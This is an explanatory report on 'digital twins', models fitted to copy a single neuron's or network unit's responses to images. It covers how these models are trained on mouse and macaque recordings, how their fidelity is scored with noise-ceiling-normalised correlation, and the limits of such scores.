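# Digital twins of neural network units: models that copy a neuron's responses, and how far they can replace it

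## What a digital twin of a neuron is and why one is built

A digital twin of a neuron is a computer model that predicts how one particular neuron would respond to any image. Researchers fit the model to the neuron's recorded responses to images they chose, then run experiments on the model instead of the neuron. The neuron may be a cell in the visual cortex of a mouse or monkey, or one unit in an artificial network that sorts photographs into categories. Most twins built so far copy brain cells. People who study artificial networks also make copies, but usually of a different kind and for different reasons.

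A unit is one element of a network that produces a single number, its activation, for each input. An artificial network computes this number directly. For a brain cell, the nearest equivalent is the firing rate, or a calcium signal that rises and falls with it. Neuroscientists call either measure the response. This report also calls a recorded brain cell a unit when the difference doesn't matter. The unit being copied is the original, and the model that copies it is the twin.

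### A unit that responds to curves

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014 that interpretability researchers have studied in unusual detail. Ten units in one of its layers respond to curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes months of work on these units, much of it on a single unit, 3b:379. That unit's activation rises above zero in only 11% of cases. It is highest when the image contains a curve at one orientation, and it falls as the curve turns away from that orientation. Brightness, colour and texture hardly affect it. This pattern of strong responses to some inputs and weak or absent responses to others is called the unit's selectivity. Training the network to classify photos produced this curve detector without anyone intending it.

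Cammarata and colleagues break the hypothesis "this unit detects curves" into several claims, any of which could be false while the others are true. One is causality, meaning that the curve itself drives the unit, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. Many of the photographs that most excite unit 3b:379 show clocks, so a researcher who looked only at those might conclude that it detects clocks. Another claim is generality, meaning that the unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. Purity is the claim that the unit has no meaningful second function. A further claim is that the family of curve units together covers every orientation.

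These are all predictions about images that nobody has tried yet, so testing them takes many images. The team drew artificial curves and angles, varied them systematically and recorded the unit's activations. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how the unit had responded to them. By the team's conservative measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit wrongly. That is plausible, since a closer look found faint curves in many of the images Cammarata had not classed as curves. However, a looser description of the unit is still possible.

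Purity is the claim most likely to fail elsewhere in the network, because many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A faithful twin of such a unit would copy all of those responses. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls polysemanticity a major limitation of the original project. That paper used sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into more specific components, and found additional curve detectors that no single unit had revealed.

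### The twin as a fitted function

A twin contains no statement about curves or anything else. It is a function. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) sets out the standard formulation: an experimenter shows stimuli S, records responses R, and looks for a function f whose predictions

R̂ = f(S)

come as close as possible to R. Neuroscientists call f an encoding model and the search for it system identification. A twin is an encoding model that researchers go on to use as a substitute for the neuron.

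The definition requires f to return a number for every image, which is more than a verbal description provides. "This unit detects curves" gives a reader only a rough idea of how the unit would respond to a clock face, whereas the twin must produce a specific value. An exact copy would even have to reproduce the neuron's quirks. Cammarata and colleagues found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift an activation by several standard deviations, and no sensible verbal description would include that. However, the definition concerns only inputs and outputs, so f doesn't have to reach its answer the way the neuron does.

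*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) gives a working definition of biological digital twins, partly because people were using the term for several different things. Its "sensory digital twin" is a model trained on recordings, usually of single neurons, to predict as accurately as possible how they respond to stimuli. It generally has a core, which extracts image features for all the neurons, and a small readout for each one. It may also take in the animal's eye position or pupil size, because a cortical cell's response depends on more than the image. An "embodied" twin is a much larger undertaking that also models the animal's movements, body and surroundings. Biophysically detailed models are instead built from the wiring and electrical properties of real cells.

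### What a copy buys

The main reason to build a twin of a brain cell is that access to the original is poor. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, used recordings from macaque monkeys that held their gaze on a spot for about two seconds at a time while 15 images appeared. Each session covered 7,500 to 15,000 different images. The team then ran 1.2 million images through twins of the same cells. Showing that many to the monkeys would have taken at least 80 sessions, and the probe did not stay in the brain between sessions.

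The responses are also noisy. A cell responds differently when the same image is shown again, whereas a twin of this kind returns the same number every time. There is no time to repeat thousands of images often enough to average out the noise. In the macaque recordings, only a small test set was repeated, with each image shown 20 to 50 times, while each training image appeared once.

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded from mice in sessions of around an hour, because the animals' attentiveness and the stability of the equipment made longer sessions difficult. One of the mice was part of MICrONS, a project to map a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, and mapping the tissue under an electron microscope destroyed it. Researchers can still run experiments in silico, using the twins of that mouse's neurons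 instead of the animal. In *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*, a Stanford news article about the work, Bai (2025) compares this to a pilot practising in a flight simulator. Andreas Tolias, the study's senior author, told her that the most promising experiments could then move to the real brain.

A twin also provides gradients, whereas an electrode records only the neuron's response to the image on the screen. Because the twin's arithmetic is known, a computer can calculate how the predicted response would change if any pixel became slightly lighter or darker. It can then use these gradients to adjust an image step by step into one that should drive the neuron very hard.

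The extra trials are predictions, not new measurements, and the short recordings that make a twin attractive also limit how accurate it can be. Mineault and colleagues extrapolated from ten earlier studies and projected that capturing 80% of the predictable variation in the responses of neurons in V4, a mid-level area of macaque visual cortex, would take about 26 hours of recording. A single session with Neuropixels, a leading type of probe, lasts three or four hours at most, but recording over several days could make up the difference.

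These difficulties don't arise with 3b:379. Anyone who has the network can feed it any image, read the exact activation, get the same value every time and compute the gradient directly. Cammarata and colleagues contrast this with neuroscience, noting that they could read and change every weight in the network and analyse billions of activations. A copy of an artificial unit therefore has to be useful for other reasons. It may take less compute to run than the original, or be easier to interpret. It may also help to check a method, since the results can be compared with the original unit.

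Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) made a copy for this last purpose in *Curve Circuits*. They worked out from InceptionV1's weights how earlier units combine to produce a curve detector, then used the core ideas to build a small network by hand. Its curve units approximated the originals across a range of sizes and orientations. The originals' activations were already easy to compute, so the copy was useful as a test of whether the team understood the mechanism well enough to rebuild it. The comparison used artificial curves, so it doesn't show how well the hand-made units would match the originals on photographs.

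### From filters to digital twins

Encoding models are much older than the name "digital twin". By the 1980s, researchers were describing cells in primary visual cortex, or V1, with Gabor functions, which are small striped patches with a definite orientation and stripe width. One of the simplest encoding models, the linear-nonlinear model, takes a weighted sum of the pixels and passes the result through a fixed curve, such as one that turns negative values into zero. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex with Deep Learning* traces the development from these models through small neural networks to today's deep ones. The early models left a great deal unexplained. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate by Bruno Olshausen and David Field that neuroscience could not account for 85% of what V1 does, although V1 is among the best understood areas of the brain.

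Deep networks improved predictions of neural responses in the 2010s. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks optimised for object recognition also predicted responses in higher visual cortex, and in 2019 Santiago Cadena and colleagues reported that deep convolutional models gave better predictions for macaque V1. Some groups still borrow features from networks trained on another task, such as classifying photographs. Others train the whole model on neural recordings, which has become more practical as datasets have grown.

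The phrase "digital twin" comes from engineering. It caught on for these models in the 2020s, and its meaning is already broadening. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) applies it to a model of human brain activity in response to sights and sounds. Adeli (2026), in *Noema*, offers a "digital visual brain" based on human fMRI scans, in which each measurement pools a very large number of neurons. Stanford researchers plan a twin of the human brain from data they will collect over five years, though according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), questions remain about whether it is feasible or useful. Because these are models of regions or whole brains, a good score for one of them is little evidence of how well anybody can copy a single cell.

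AI interpretability researchers also copy neurons, but by a different method. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work by Steven Bills and colleagues, which used language models to write and evaluate descriptions of the units inside other language models. That kind of evaluation relies on a simulator, a model that predicts the unit's activations from the description alone. The simulated neuron is also a copy, but all its information about the original comes from a few words.

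### Predicting, screening and explaining

Researchers want twins for three jobs. The first is prediction, which means giving the right response to an image that was not in the training data. The second is screening, which means trying many hypotheses or candidate images on the twin to find the few worth testing on the original. The third is explanation, which means showing what the neuron combines, and in what steps, to produce its response. Success at one job does not guarantee success at another, so a result about twins applies only to the job it tested.

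Screening is harder than prediction because searching for the image with the highest predicted response also favors images whose responses the twin most overestimates. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a case where this mattered. Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues took leading models that appeared to predict brain activity equally well and used each to design images that should set a neuron's firing to a series of chosen levels. When they showed the images to monkeys, they found differences between the models that the prediction scores had not revealed.

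A twin can also pass a screening test and explain very little. Karantzas and colleagues concluded from the macaque twins that many visual neurons are each excited by one kind of image feature and suppressed by another, but their analysis could not determine whether the suppression comes directly from inhibitory cells or by some other path. This is partly because different mechanisms can produce much the same output. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) compared eight twins of mouse V1 that had the same training data but different designs. Two had almost identical prediction scores, 0.527 and 0.533, yet a simple classifier could identify the orientation of a grating with 78% accuracy from the internal activity of one and only 61% from that of the other. At most one of them can match the mouse in this respect. Prediction scores were still informative,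 since twins with higher scores tended to do better on this test too.

A model can also predict well without being easy to understand. A Gabor function is easy to understand and fits theories of efficient coding, but Lad and colleagues note that no comparably simple framework exists for the areas beyond V1. Deep networks predict responses in those areas well, but they are opaque.

Researchers disagree about how much this opacity matters. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told The Brown Daily Herald (2026) that "you can't explain one black box with another black box". *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) gives the example of Ptolemy, whose system of circles predicted the positions of the planets without describing what moves them. But the same paper says that the mechanisms inside a model may yield theoretical insight even where they differ from the brain's. The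 Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault argued in print in November 2026 over whether models that predict brain activity will help to explain it.

The best reply to Pavlick is that a twin is easier to inspect than a brain. Lima and colleagues point out that a twin is not a model of the cortical circuit, but an experimenter can measure all its internal units under any stimulus, which is impossible in an animal. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) shrank a model of macaque V4 until they could follow its computations. This led them to a hypothesis about the circuit behind cells that respond to dots, and physiologists can test that hypothesis in the animal.

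## How a twin is trained to copy a neuron's responses

Training a twin means adjusting a model's weights until its outputs come close to the recorded responses. Recording time is short, and a neuron's response can depend on complicated combinations of pixels, so much of a twin's design is meant to reduce the number of images needed for training.

### From images to numbers

*The Sensorium competition on predicting large-scale mouse primary visual cortex activity* (Willeke, Fahey and colleagues, 2022) presents data and a baseline model for a public contest. The procedure is typical of work on mice. The researchers drew photographs at random from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, cropped them to fit the monitor and removed the colour. Each image followed a short blank and stayed on the screen for half a second. The mice were on a treadmill with their heads fixed while a microscope recorded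 calcium signals from neurons in V1. The researchers averaged each neuron's signal from 50 to 550 milliseconds after the image appeared, which gave one number per neuron per image.

The dataset lists 54,569 units, but the team estimates that they come from a little over 28,000 neurons. The software that found the cells in the microscope's images often counted the same cell more than once, because the imaging planes were only 5 micrometres apart.

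The timing of the images also affects what a twin can copy. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, showed each image for only 60 milliseconds, with no gaps, and counted a neuron's spikes between 40 and 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. They chose this pace to fit in as many images as possible. Signals returning to V1 from later areas take time, so most would have arrived after this window. A twin fitted to these counts therefore copies only the neuron's initial response to an image.

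Researchers then divide the data into three parts. They fit the weights on a training set, use a validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and keep a test set for the final score. In most of the Sensorium recordings, a mouse saw 5,000 images once each and another 100 images ten times each. Willeke and colleagues trained on 90% of the images shown once, validated on the other 10%, and tested on the repeated images.

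The validation set helps catch overfitting, which happens when a model starts to learn the noise in its training data. After each pass through the training images, the team checked the model's predictions on the validation images. If the predictions hadn't improved for five passes, the team went back to the best version so far. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex with Deep Learning* describes the model that won the contest's image-only track. Its developers trained several models on different splits of the data and averaged their predictions. Most of the benefit came from the first five models.

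### The core and the readout

Most twins have the same general form:

r̂ = f(w · φ(x) + b)

Here x is the image and φ(x) is the list of features that the core extracts from it. The readout multiplies these features by the neuron's own weights w, sums the results and adds a baseline b. The output nonlinearity f keeps the prediction from going below zero, since a neuron cannot fire a negative number of spikes. Cadena and colleagues used an exponential for f in one of their models. Willeke and colleagues used a function that is a straight line for positive inputs and flattens towards zero for negative ones.

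The core is usually a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Its output is a stack of maps, one for each feature, and φᵢⱼₖ(x) is the strength of feature k at position (i, j). A readout therefore has to learn which part of the image affects the neuron (its receptive field) and which features matter there. Giving every feature at every position its own weight leaves many weights to fit. In one of Cadena and colleagues' models, the core produced 256 maps of 10 by 10 positions, so each neuron needed 25,600 weights and a baseline, but the team had only 7,250 images.

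Klindt, Ecker and colleagues (2017), in *Neural system identification for large populations separating "what" and "where"*, reduced this number by splitting each weight into two factors:

wᵢⱼₖ = mᵢⱼ uₖ

The mask m has one weight per position, shared across all features, and u has one weight per feature, shared across all positions. For 32 maps of 28 by 28 positions, this takes 784 + 32 = 816 weights instead of 25,088. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of the mask to zero, leaving a small patch where the neuron's receptive field should be. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* splits the mask further into one set of weights for columns and another for rows.

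Willeke and colleagues used an even simpler readout, which takes the features at a single point. That point is hard to find because sampling one location gives no information about whether a distant one would be better. During training, the program therefore draws the location at random from a bell-shaped distribution around its current estimate. The distribution starts wide and narrows as the estimate improves, and the finished twin uses its centre. Neighbouring cells in V1 respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, so a small network shared by all the neurons also learns to estimate each receptive field's position from the cell's location in the cortex.

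These simplifications assume that a neuron responds to the same mixture of features everywhere in its receptive field. Cadena and colleagues used features from an object-recognition network and got worse predictions from the split readout than from the full one. They suspect that those features weren't suited to such a restricted readout.

### Task-driven twins

A task-driven twin takes its core from a network that someone has already trained to do something else, usually to recognise objects. The core stays fixed, and only the readout has to learn from the neuron. The simplest way to fit it is ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

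Σₙ (rₙ − w · φ(xₙ))² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first sum is the squared error over the training images. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, if the core has more features than there are training images, infinitely many sets of weights would usually fit the data perfectly, and most would predict new images badly. The weights that minimize the total have an exact formula, w = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀr, where each row of Φ holds the features of one image, r lists the responses and I is the identity matrix.

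Suppose a core supplies two features, the strength of a curve and the strength of a texture, and an experimenter records a neuron's responses to images A, B and C. This example omits the baseline, and f sets negative values to zero. With λ = 1, the minimum lies where 3w₁ + w₂ = 10 and w₁ + 3w₂ = 6, so the curve weight w₁ is 3 and the texture weight w₂ is 1. Without a penalty, the weights would be about 4.67 and 0.67.

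| Image | Curve | Texture | Recorded response | Prediction, no penalty | Prediction, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4.67 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5.33 | 4 |
| D (new) | 2 | 1 | not recorded | 10 | 7 |

The ridge weights fit the recorded responses less closely, with a squared error of 5 instead of 0.33, but their penalty is 10 instead of 22.2, so their total is lower. These three images don't show which prediction for image D is better. In practice, the experimenter would try several values of λ and keep the one that best predicted the validation images. Both predictions for D assume that doubling the curve strength doubles its contribution, although no training image had a curve that strong.

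Ridge regression shrinks weights but rarely makes any of them exactly zero. Cadena and colleagues expected most features to be irrelevant to any given neuron, so they instead used penalties that favoured readouts with few nonzero weights, smooth changes between neighbouring positions, and few feature maps. Removing all of these penalties reduced the model's accuracy by more than a third.

The team also had to choose which features to borrow from VGG-19, an object-recognition network with 16 convolutional layers, so they fitted a separate readout to each layer. The fifth layer gave the best predictions. The best layer could change when the team fed the images in at a different scale, because units in later layers cover a larger area of the image.

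Another choice is the task the network was originally trained on. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares features from 23 networks that share an architecture and training images but were trained on different tasks, so any difference in how well they predict V4 neurons comes from the task. In *Mouse vs. AI* (2025), a benchmark built around a virtual environment, the features come from artificial agents that learn a visual task that real mice also performed.

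### Data-driven twins

A data-driven twin learns its core and its readouts together from neural recordings. Klindt and colleagues fitted theirs by minimising squared error, while the other data-driven models in this section mostly use a Poisson loss, which for one response is

r̂ − r log r̂

This is the negative logarithm of the probability of observing r spikes when the expected number is r̂, leaving out a term that doesn't depend on the prediction. It accounts for the way spike counts usually vary more when the average is higher. If a neuron fires 3 spikes when the twin predicted 1, and 52 when it predicted 50, the squared error is 4 both times. The Poisson loss exceeds its lowest possible value by about 1.3 for the prediction of 1, but by only 0.04 for the prediction of 50, because a miss of two spikes is ordinary when 50 are expected. Calcium signals aren't spike counts, so the formula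 fits them less naturally, but Wang and colleagues still got predictions 9.6% more accurate with it than with squared error.

Cadena and colleagues fitted a task-driven model and a data-driven model to the same 166 macaque neurons, and the two were similarly accurate. The task-driven model did equally well with a fifth of the images, which suggests that its borrowed features limited its accuracy more than the amount of data did. The data-driven model needed the whole dataset and might have improved with more. A task-driven core is therefore the safer choice for a short recording from a few neurons.

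For mice, researchers increasingly use data-driven cores, partly because a microscope can record thousands of neurons at once. *Generalization in data-driven models of primary visual cortex* reports that a core trained on neurons from several mice outperformed borrowed object-recognition features by 33% when both were tested on a new mouse.

### Why neurons share a core

Klindt and colleagues explain the benefit of sharing with a thought experiment. Suppose ten neurons compute the same function at ten different, known places in the image. An experimenter could shift the images to line the neurons up, pool the recordings, and fit one model with ten times as much data as would be available for fitting each neuron separately.

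The team then simulated noisy neurons of this kind without giving the model their locations. A network fitted to ten neurons together needed less than a quarter of the data that ridge regression on single neurons needed for the same accuracy. Fitting 100 neurons together helped more, but going from 100 to 1,000 added less. By then, the remaining difficulty seemed to be locating each neuron's receptive field. With only 256 stimuli, the network for 1,000 neurons learned a cleaner filter than ridge regression did with 4,096, but its predictions were still worse.

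Cells in V1 don't all compute the same function, but they receive their input through the same earlier stages, and many compute similar functions in different parts of the visual field. Sharing a network across neurons isn't strictly necessary, though. *Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network* describes a separate network for each of 2,455 mouse neurons. Each network was trained on at most 2,200 images, but they still predicted responses better than ridge regression did.

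A shared core may also predict the responses of unusual neurons poorly. The training loss sums the errors of all the neurons, so a feature that only a few use has little influence on what the core learns. A readout can't make up for a missing feature, because it can only combine the features the core supplies.

A core can be shared across animals as well as neurons. Wang and colleagues trained a core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. They then froze the core's weights and, for each new mouse, fitted only the readouts and the small modules that handle eye movements and behaviour. Each readout consists of a position, 512 feature weights and a baseline. Models with the frozen core, fitted on less than 30 minutes of video, matched the accuracy of models trained from scratch on more than 60 minutes from a single mouse.

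This saving mattered for the MICrONS mouse because its 14 recordings had to fit into as short a period as possible and yielded only 33 to 53 minutes of training data each. *Generalization in data-driven models of primary visual cortex* reports a similar saving with still images, where a transferred core needed 40% of the data to match direct training. All of these transfers were between mice, so they don't show that a core would transfer to another species.

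### Eye position, pupil size and running

A mouse with a fixed head can still move its eyes, which shifts a neuron's receptive field to a different part of the screen. Without a correction, the resulting change in response would appear as noise. Willeke and colleagues tracked the pupil with a camera and passed its position to a small "shifter" network, which calculates how far to move every readout's location for that image. Wang and colleagues instead traced rays from a simulated retina to the monitor to work out what the eye would have received. The problem is smaller in monkeys that hold their gaze on a spot, and Cadena and colleagues checked that their monkeys' gaze stayed within about 0.42 degrees of the spot.

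Running speed, pupil size and how fast the pupil is changing size partly reflect the animal's internal state, which also affects the neuron's response. Willeke and colleagues turned each measurement into an extra image with the same value at every pixel, and fed it to the core along with the photograph. This lets behaviour interact with the visual features in complicated ways, whereas adding the measurements at the end could only raise or lower the response. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) uses the same arrangement. The gain from including behaviour can be modest. When Wang and colleagues removed the module for running and pupil size from their model, accuracy fell by 2.8%, and removing the eye-movement module lowered it by 2.3%.

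Anyone who runs a twin with these inputs on a new photograph must also supply a pupil size and a running speed, so the twin may predict different responses to the same image. *OmniMouse* (2026) also accepts the activity of other recorded neurons as input. It could forecast a second of neural activity from the preceding second about as well as it could predict activity from the video. Such a model may predict recordings very well, but when it relies on other neurons, an experimenter can't use it to find out how a cell would respond to an image that no animal has seen.

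### Choosing the images and the neurons

In the worked example, images A and B each contained only one feature. Suppose the experimenter had shown only image C, which contains both the curve and the texture. Any two weights that add up to 5 would then fit perfectly, and the experimenter could not tell which feature drove the neuron, however many times they repeated the image. Ridge regression would give the two features equal weights, but only because that makes the penalty smallest. Photographs cause a milder form of this problem because many features tend to occur together in them.

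A twin can't learn how a neuron responds to features that are missing from its training images. Lad and colleagues' macaque V1 twins came from recordings with greyscale images, which contain no evidence about how the cells respond to colour, although the team's V4 twins came from recordings with colour images. Willeke and colleagues used still photographs, so their model can't learn about responses to motion. It also receives each photograph at only 36 by 64 pixels, or about half a pixel per degree of the mouse's visual field, so it can't capture responses to finer detail.

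Within such limits, the choice of training images can matter less than expected. Cadena and colleagues showed their monkeys 1,450 photographs and four kinds of texture generated from them. The simplest kind reproduced only very local statistics and looked more like noise than a natural scene. Yet models trained on those textures alone predicted responses to photographs about as well as models trained on the same number of photographs. This may be particular to V1, where receptive fields are small and the preferred patterns are fairly simple. If a V4 cell responds to a rare combination of shape and colour, a set of textures might never include it.

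Researchers can also use what the model has learned so far to choose the next images, which is called active learning. For example, they can train several twins on the existing data and show the animal the images on which the twins' predictions differ most, since any response will contradict some of those predictions. The experimenter has to fit models during the recording or between sessions, and still needs a separate, ordinary set of test images, because the selected ones are not a fair sample. Choosing high-contrast images in advance is simpler and may work better. In 2020 Benjamin Cowley and Jonathan Pillow reported that "gaudy" images, photographs pushed to extreme contrast, reduced the number of images needed to train deep models of visual cortex, and gave better results than images that active-learning algorithms picked during training.

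Finally, researchers decide which neurons to keep. They usually start with reliability, the share of a neuron's variance that comes from the image rather than from noise:

(Var[r] − σ²) / Var[r]

Here σ² is the average variance between responses to the same image. Cadena and colleagues required at least 15%, which left 166 of the 262 neurons they had isolated in usable sessions. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* keeps 14,504 of 29,608 neurons. After training, researchers can also discard neurons whose twins predict poorly, but if they use the test images for this, the remaining scores will be inflated.

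Discarding unreliable neurons is reasonable, since a twin can't learn much from responses that are mostly noise. But results from twins may then describe only half to two-thirds of the recorded cells. A neuron can also fail the reliability test because none of the images contained what it responds to, and it might have passed with different images.

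## How well twins predict unseen images, and how fidelity is scored

The basic test of a twin compares its predictions for the test-set images with the recorded responses. Researchers summarize this comparison as one score per neuron, but they don't all use the same measure. The same twin can score 0.29 by one measure and 0.75 by another, so scores from different papers mean little unless the reader knows how each team calculated them.

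### From correlation to explainable variance

The most common measure is the Pearson correlation. For one neuron it is

corr(r̂, r) = Cov(r̂, r) / √(Var(r̂) Var(r))

where r̂ is the twin's prediction, r is the recorded response, and the covariance and variances run over the test images. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the responses, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. A second measure, explained variance, looks at what remains after subtracting the prediction from the response:

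VE = 1 − Var(r − r̂) / Var(r)

Either measure can use the response to a single showing of each image or the average over n repeats. Even a perfect twin would fall short of 1 on both, because part of the recorded response is noise. Let S be the variance that comes from the images and σ² the variance between repeats of the same image. A twin that returned the neuron's true mean response to every image would correlate with the n-repeat averages at

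c = √(S / (S + σ²/n))

This is the noise ceiling, c. For single trials, n is 1. Dividing the raw correlation by c gives the normalised correlation (CC_norm), and squaring that gives the share of explainable variance the twin captures. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues recommended the normalised correlation as the standard score in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (2016), and many groups now use it.

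Take a cell for which only 15% of the variance in single responses comes from the images, the lowest reliability that Cadena and colleagues accepted in their macaque study. With ten repeats of each test image, its ceiling is √(0.15 / (0.15 + 0.085)), or 0.80. Suppose a twin's predictions correlate with the averaged responses at 0.60. The scores for this one twin are then:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
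|---|---|---|
| Correlation with single trials | 0.75 × √0.15 | 0.29 |
| Correlation with the average of ten repeats | from the data | 0.60 |
| Normalised correlation | 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Share of explainable variance | 0.75² | 0.56 |

These numbers are close to real ones. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex with Deep Learning* describes the model that won the Sensorium contest's image-only track. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.600 with the repeat averages and captured 55.8% of the explainable variance. The winning score on single trials was 0.33, according to *OmniMouse*.

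People sometimes confuse the last two rows of the table. *TRIBE* (2025), which presents a model of fMRI responses across the whole human brain, reports a normalised correlation of 0.54 as "54% of explainable variance". The correct percentage comes from squaring the correlation, which gives about 29%.

### Estimating the ceiling

Nobody can measure S and σ² directly, but repeated images make it possible to estimate them. Averaging n repeats leaves S unchanged and divides the noise by n, so the variance of the averages is S + σ²/n. The variance of a single repeat, V₁, is S + σ². Solving the two equations gives

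S = (n Var(r̄) − V₁) / (n − 1)

where r̄ is the average response to an image. An older method splits the repeats into two halves, correlates the average of one half with the average of the other, and calculates the ceiling from that correlation h as √(2h / (1 + h)). The answer depends on the split, and 20 repeats allow 92,378 different splits. Schoppe and colleagues showed that the direct formula makes this resampling unnecessary.

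Both methods assume that the neuron's underlying response to an image stays the same across repeats. That may be false, since the image becomes more familiar each time it is shown. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the response does change, the estimators count the change as noise and put the ceiling too low, which makes the normalised score too high. More repeats reduce this error. Noise shared between repeats makes the ceiling too high and the score too low, because the estimators count it as part of the response to the image.

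When the estimated ceiling may be too low, Maier and colleagues advise reporting an interval from the raw correlation to the normalised one, capped at 1. For the cell above, that would be 0.60 to 0.75. They checked their theory on simulated data, fMRI and EEG, so the size of the error in single-cell recordings is still unknown.

### What a high correlation can hide

Correlation ignores scale and offset. If a neuron fires 2, 4 and 10 spikes in response to three images and its twin predicts 101, 102 and 105, the correlation is a perfect 1. Explained variance ignores the offset too, but it penalises the scale error and comes out at 0.75. The Sensorium contest's second measure, the fraction of explainable variance explained, penalises both, because it starts from the mean squared error (MSE) on single trials:

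FEVE = 1 − (MSE − σ²) / (Var(r) − σ²)

Schoppe and colleagues prefer a measure that ignores errors of scale and offset, because anyone can correct these by multiplying the predictions by one number and adding another. That adjustment doesn't help a model that fails to follow the pattern of the responses. They also showed that a measure combining both kinds of error can be confusing. When they blended a network's predictions with 60% random noise, its signal power explained fell to −39%, although the predictions still followed some of the main peaks in the neuron's firing. A model that predicts the same firing rate for everything scores zero on that measure. Their argument holds for comparing models, but anyone using a twin in place of a neuron still has to correct the scale and offset, or the twin will give the wrong firing rates.

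A more serious problem arises with selective neurons. A neuron might stay silent for 90 of 100 test images, fire 8 spikes for each of five others and 12 for each of the remaining five, which would make it about as selective as the curve detector 3b:379. If its twin correctly predicts the silences but swaps the 8s and 12s, the correlation is still 0.91, because about 96% of the variance comes from the difference between silence and firing. The twin scores well but is wrong about which images drive the neuron hardest, which is all that matters to a researcher searching for the neuron's favourite image.

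The test set may also contain none of the images that drive a neuron strongly. If one photograph in 500 does so, a random set of 100 has an 82% chance of including none. Scoring strong responses separately is one partial remedy. *Network Receptive Field Modeling Reveals Extensive Integration and Multi-feature Selectivity in Auditory Cortical Neurons* does this for cells that respond to sound, reporting an error for peak activity alongside the normalised correlation. Separate scores are still uncommon in work on visual twins.

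Papers usually report the mean or median over neurons, which hides a wide spread. In an analysis of the Sensorium winner by its developers, 48.5% of neurons had a correlation above 0.65 and 6.8% were below 0.35. The analysis covered 39,255 neurons from the five mice whose test responses were public. A neuroscientist who plans to study one cell needs that cell's score.

### The mouse foundation model

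Wang and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of prediction, recording about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice that watched natural videos. They trained the core on eight of these mice, then fitted new readouts for four other mice, with between 8,014 and 10,246 neurons each. To see how much data a new mouse needs, they fitted its readout on between 4 and 76 minutes of its video recordings. They compared the results with a separate model for each new mouse, trained from scratch on the same recordings.

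With less than 30 minutes of training data, the twins with the shared core passed a median normalised correlation of 0.65 on new natural videos in all four mice. At that median, half of the neurons have a twin that captures less than about 42% of the explainable variance, which is still good by the standards of the field. Even without the shared core, the team's design was 25% to 46% more accurate than the previous best model of responses to video when the team trained both on the same data. Accuracy was similar in V1 and in three higher visual areas, where cells respond to more complex features.

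For the MICrONS mouse, which had less training data, the shared core raised the median score from a range of 0.48–0.65 across recordings to 0.58–0.76. (The fitted readouts turned out to carry some information about the cells' anatomy as well.)

The harder test used five kinds of stimulus that neither the core nor the readouts had met in training:

- still photographs
- drifting Gabor patches
- flashing dots
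- noise patterns that move in one direction
- fields of moving dots, some of them moving together

The shared core improved predictions for all five stimulus types. With drifting Gabors, models using the core needed only 16 minutes of natural video from a new mouse to reach a median score above 0.55, while models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. A score of 0.55 corresponds to about 30% of the explainable variance. So the twins had learned something that applied beyond natural video, but a researcher who used them to predict the response to a particular Gabor would often be wrong.

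The twins did better on summary properties of a neuron. The team measured orientation tuning in about 30,000 living neurons from three mice, then repeated the measurement on the twins with the same moving noise patterns. They scored each neuron with an index that is 0 for a cell that responds equally to every orientation and 1 for a cell that responds to only one. Among the 11% of neurons whose twins scored above 0.5, the twin's preferred orientation differed from the living cell's by a median of 4 degrees. Among the 43% whose twins scored above 0.3, the median difference was 7 degrees. Random guesses would be off by a median of 45 degrees. For neurons with strong spatial tuning, the preferred position on the screen differed by about 2 degrees of visual angle.

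This result is impressive for twins trained only on natural video. But predicting a preferred orientation is easier than predicting individual responses, because a preferred orientation summarises many presentations and some of the errors cancel. The figures also exclude the majority of neurons, which are more weakly tuned and whose preferred orientation is harder to define.

### Whether more data still helps

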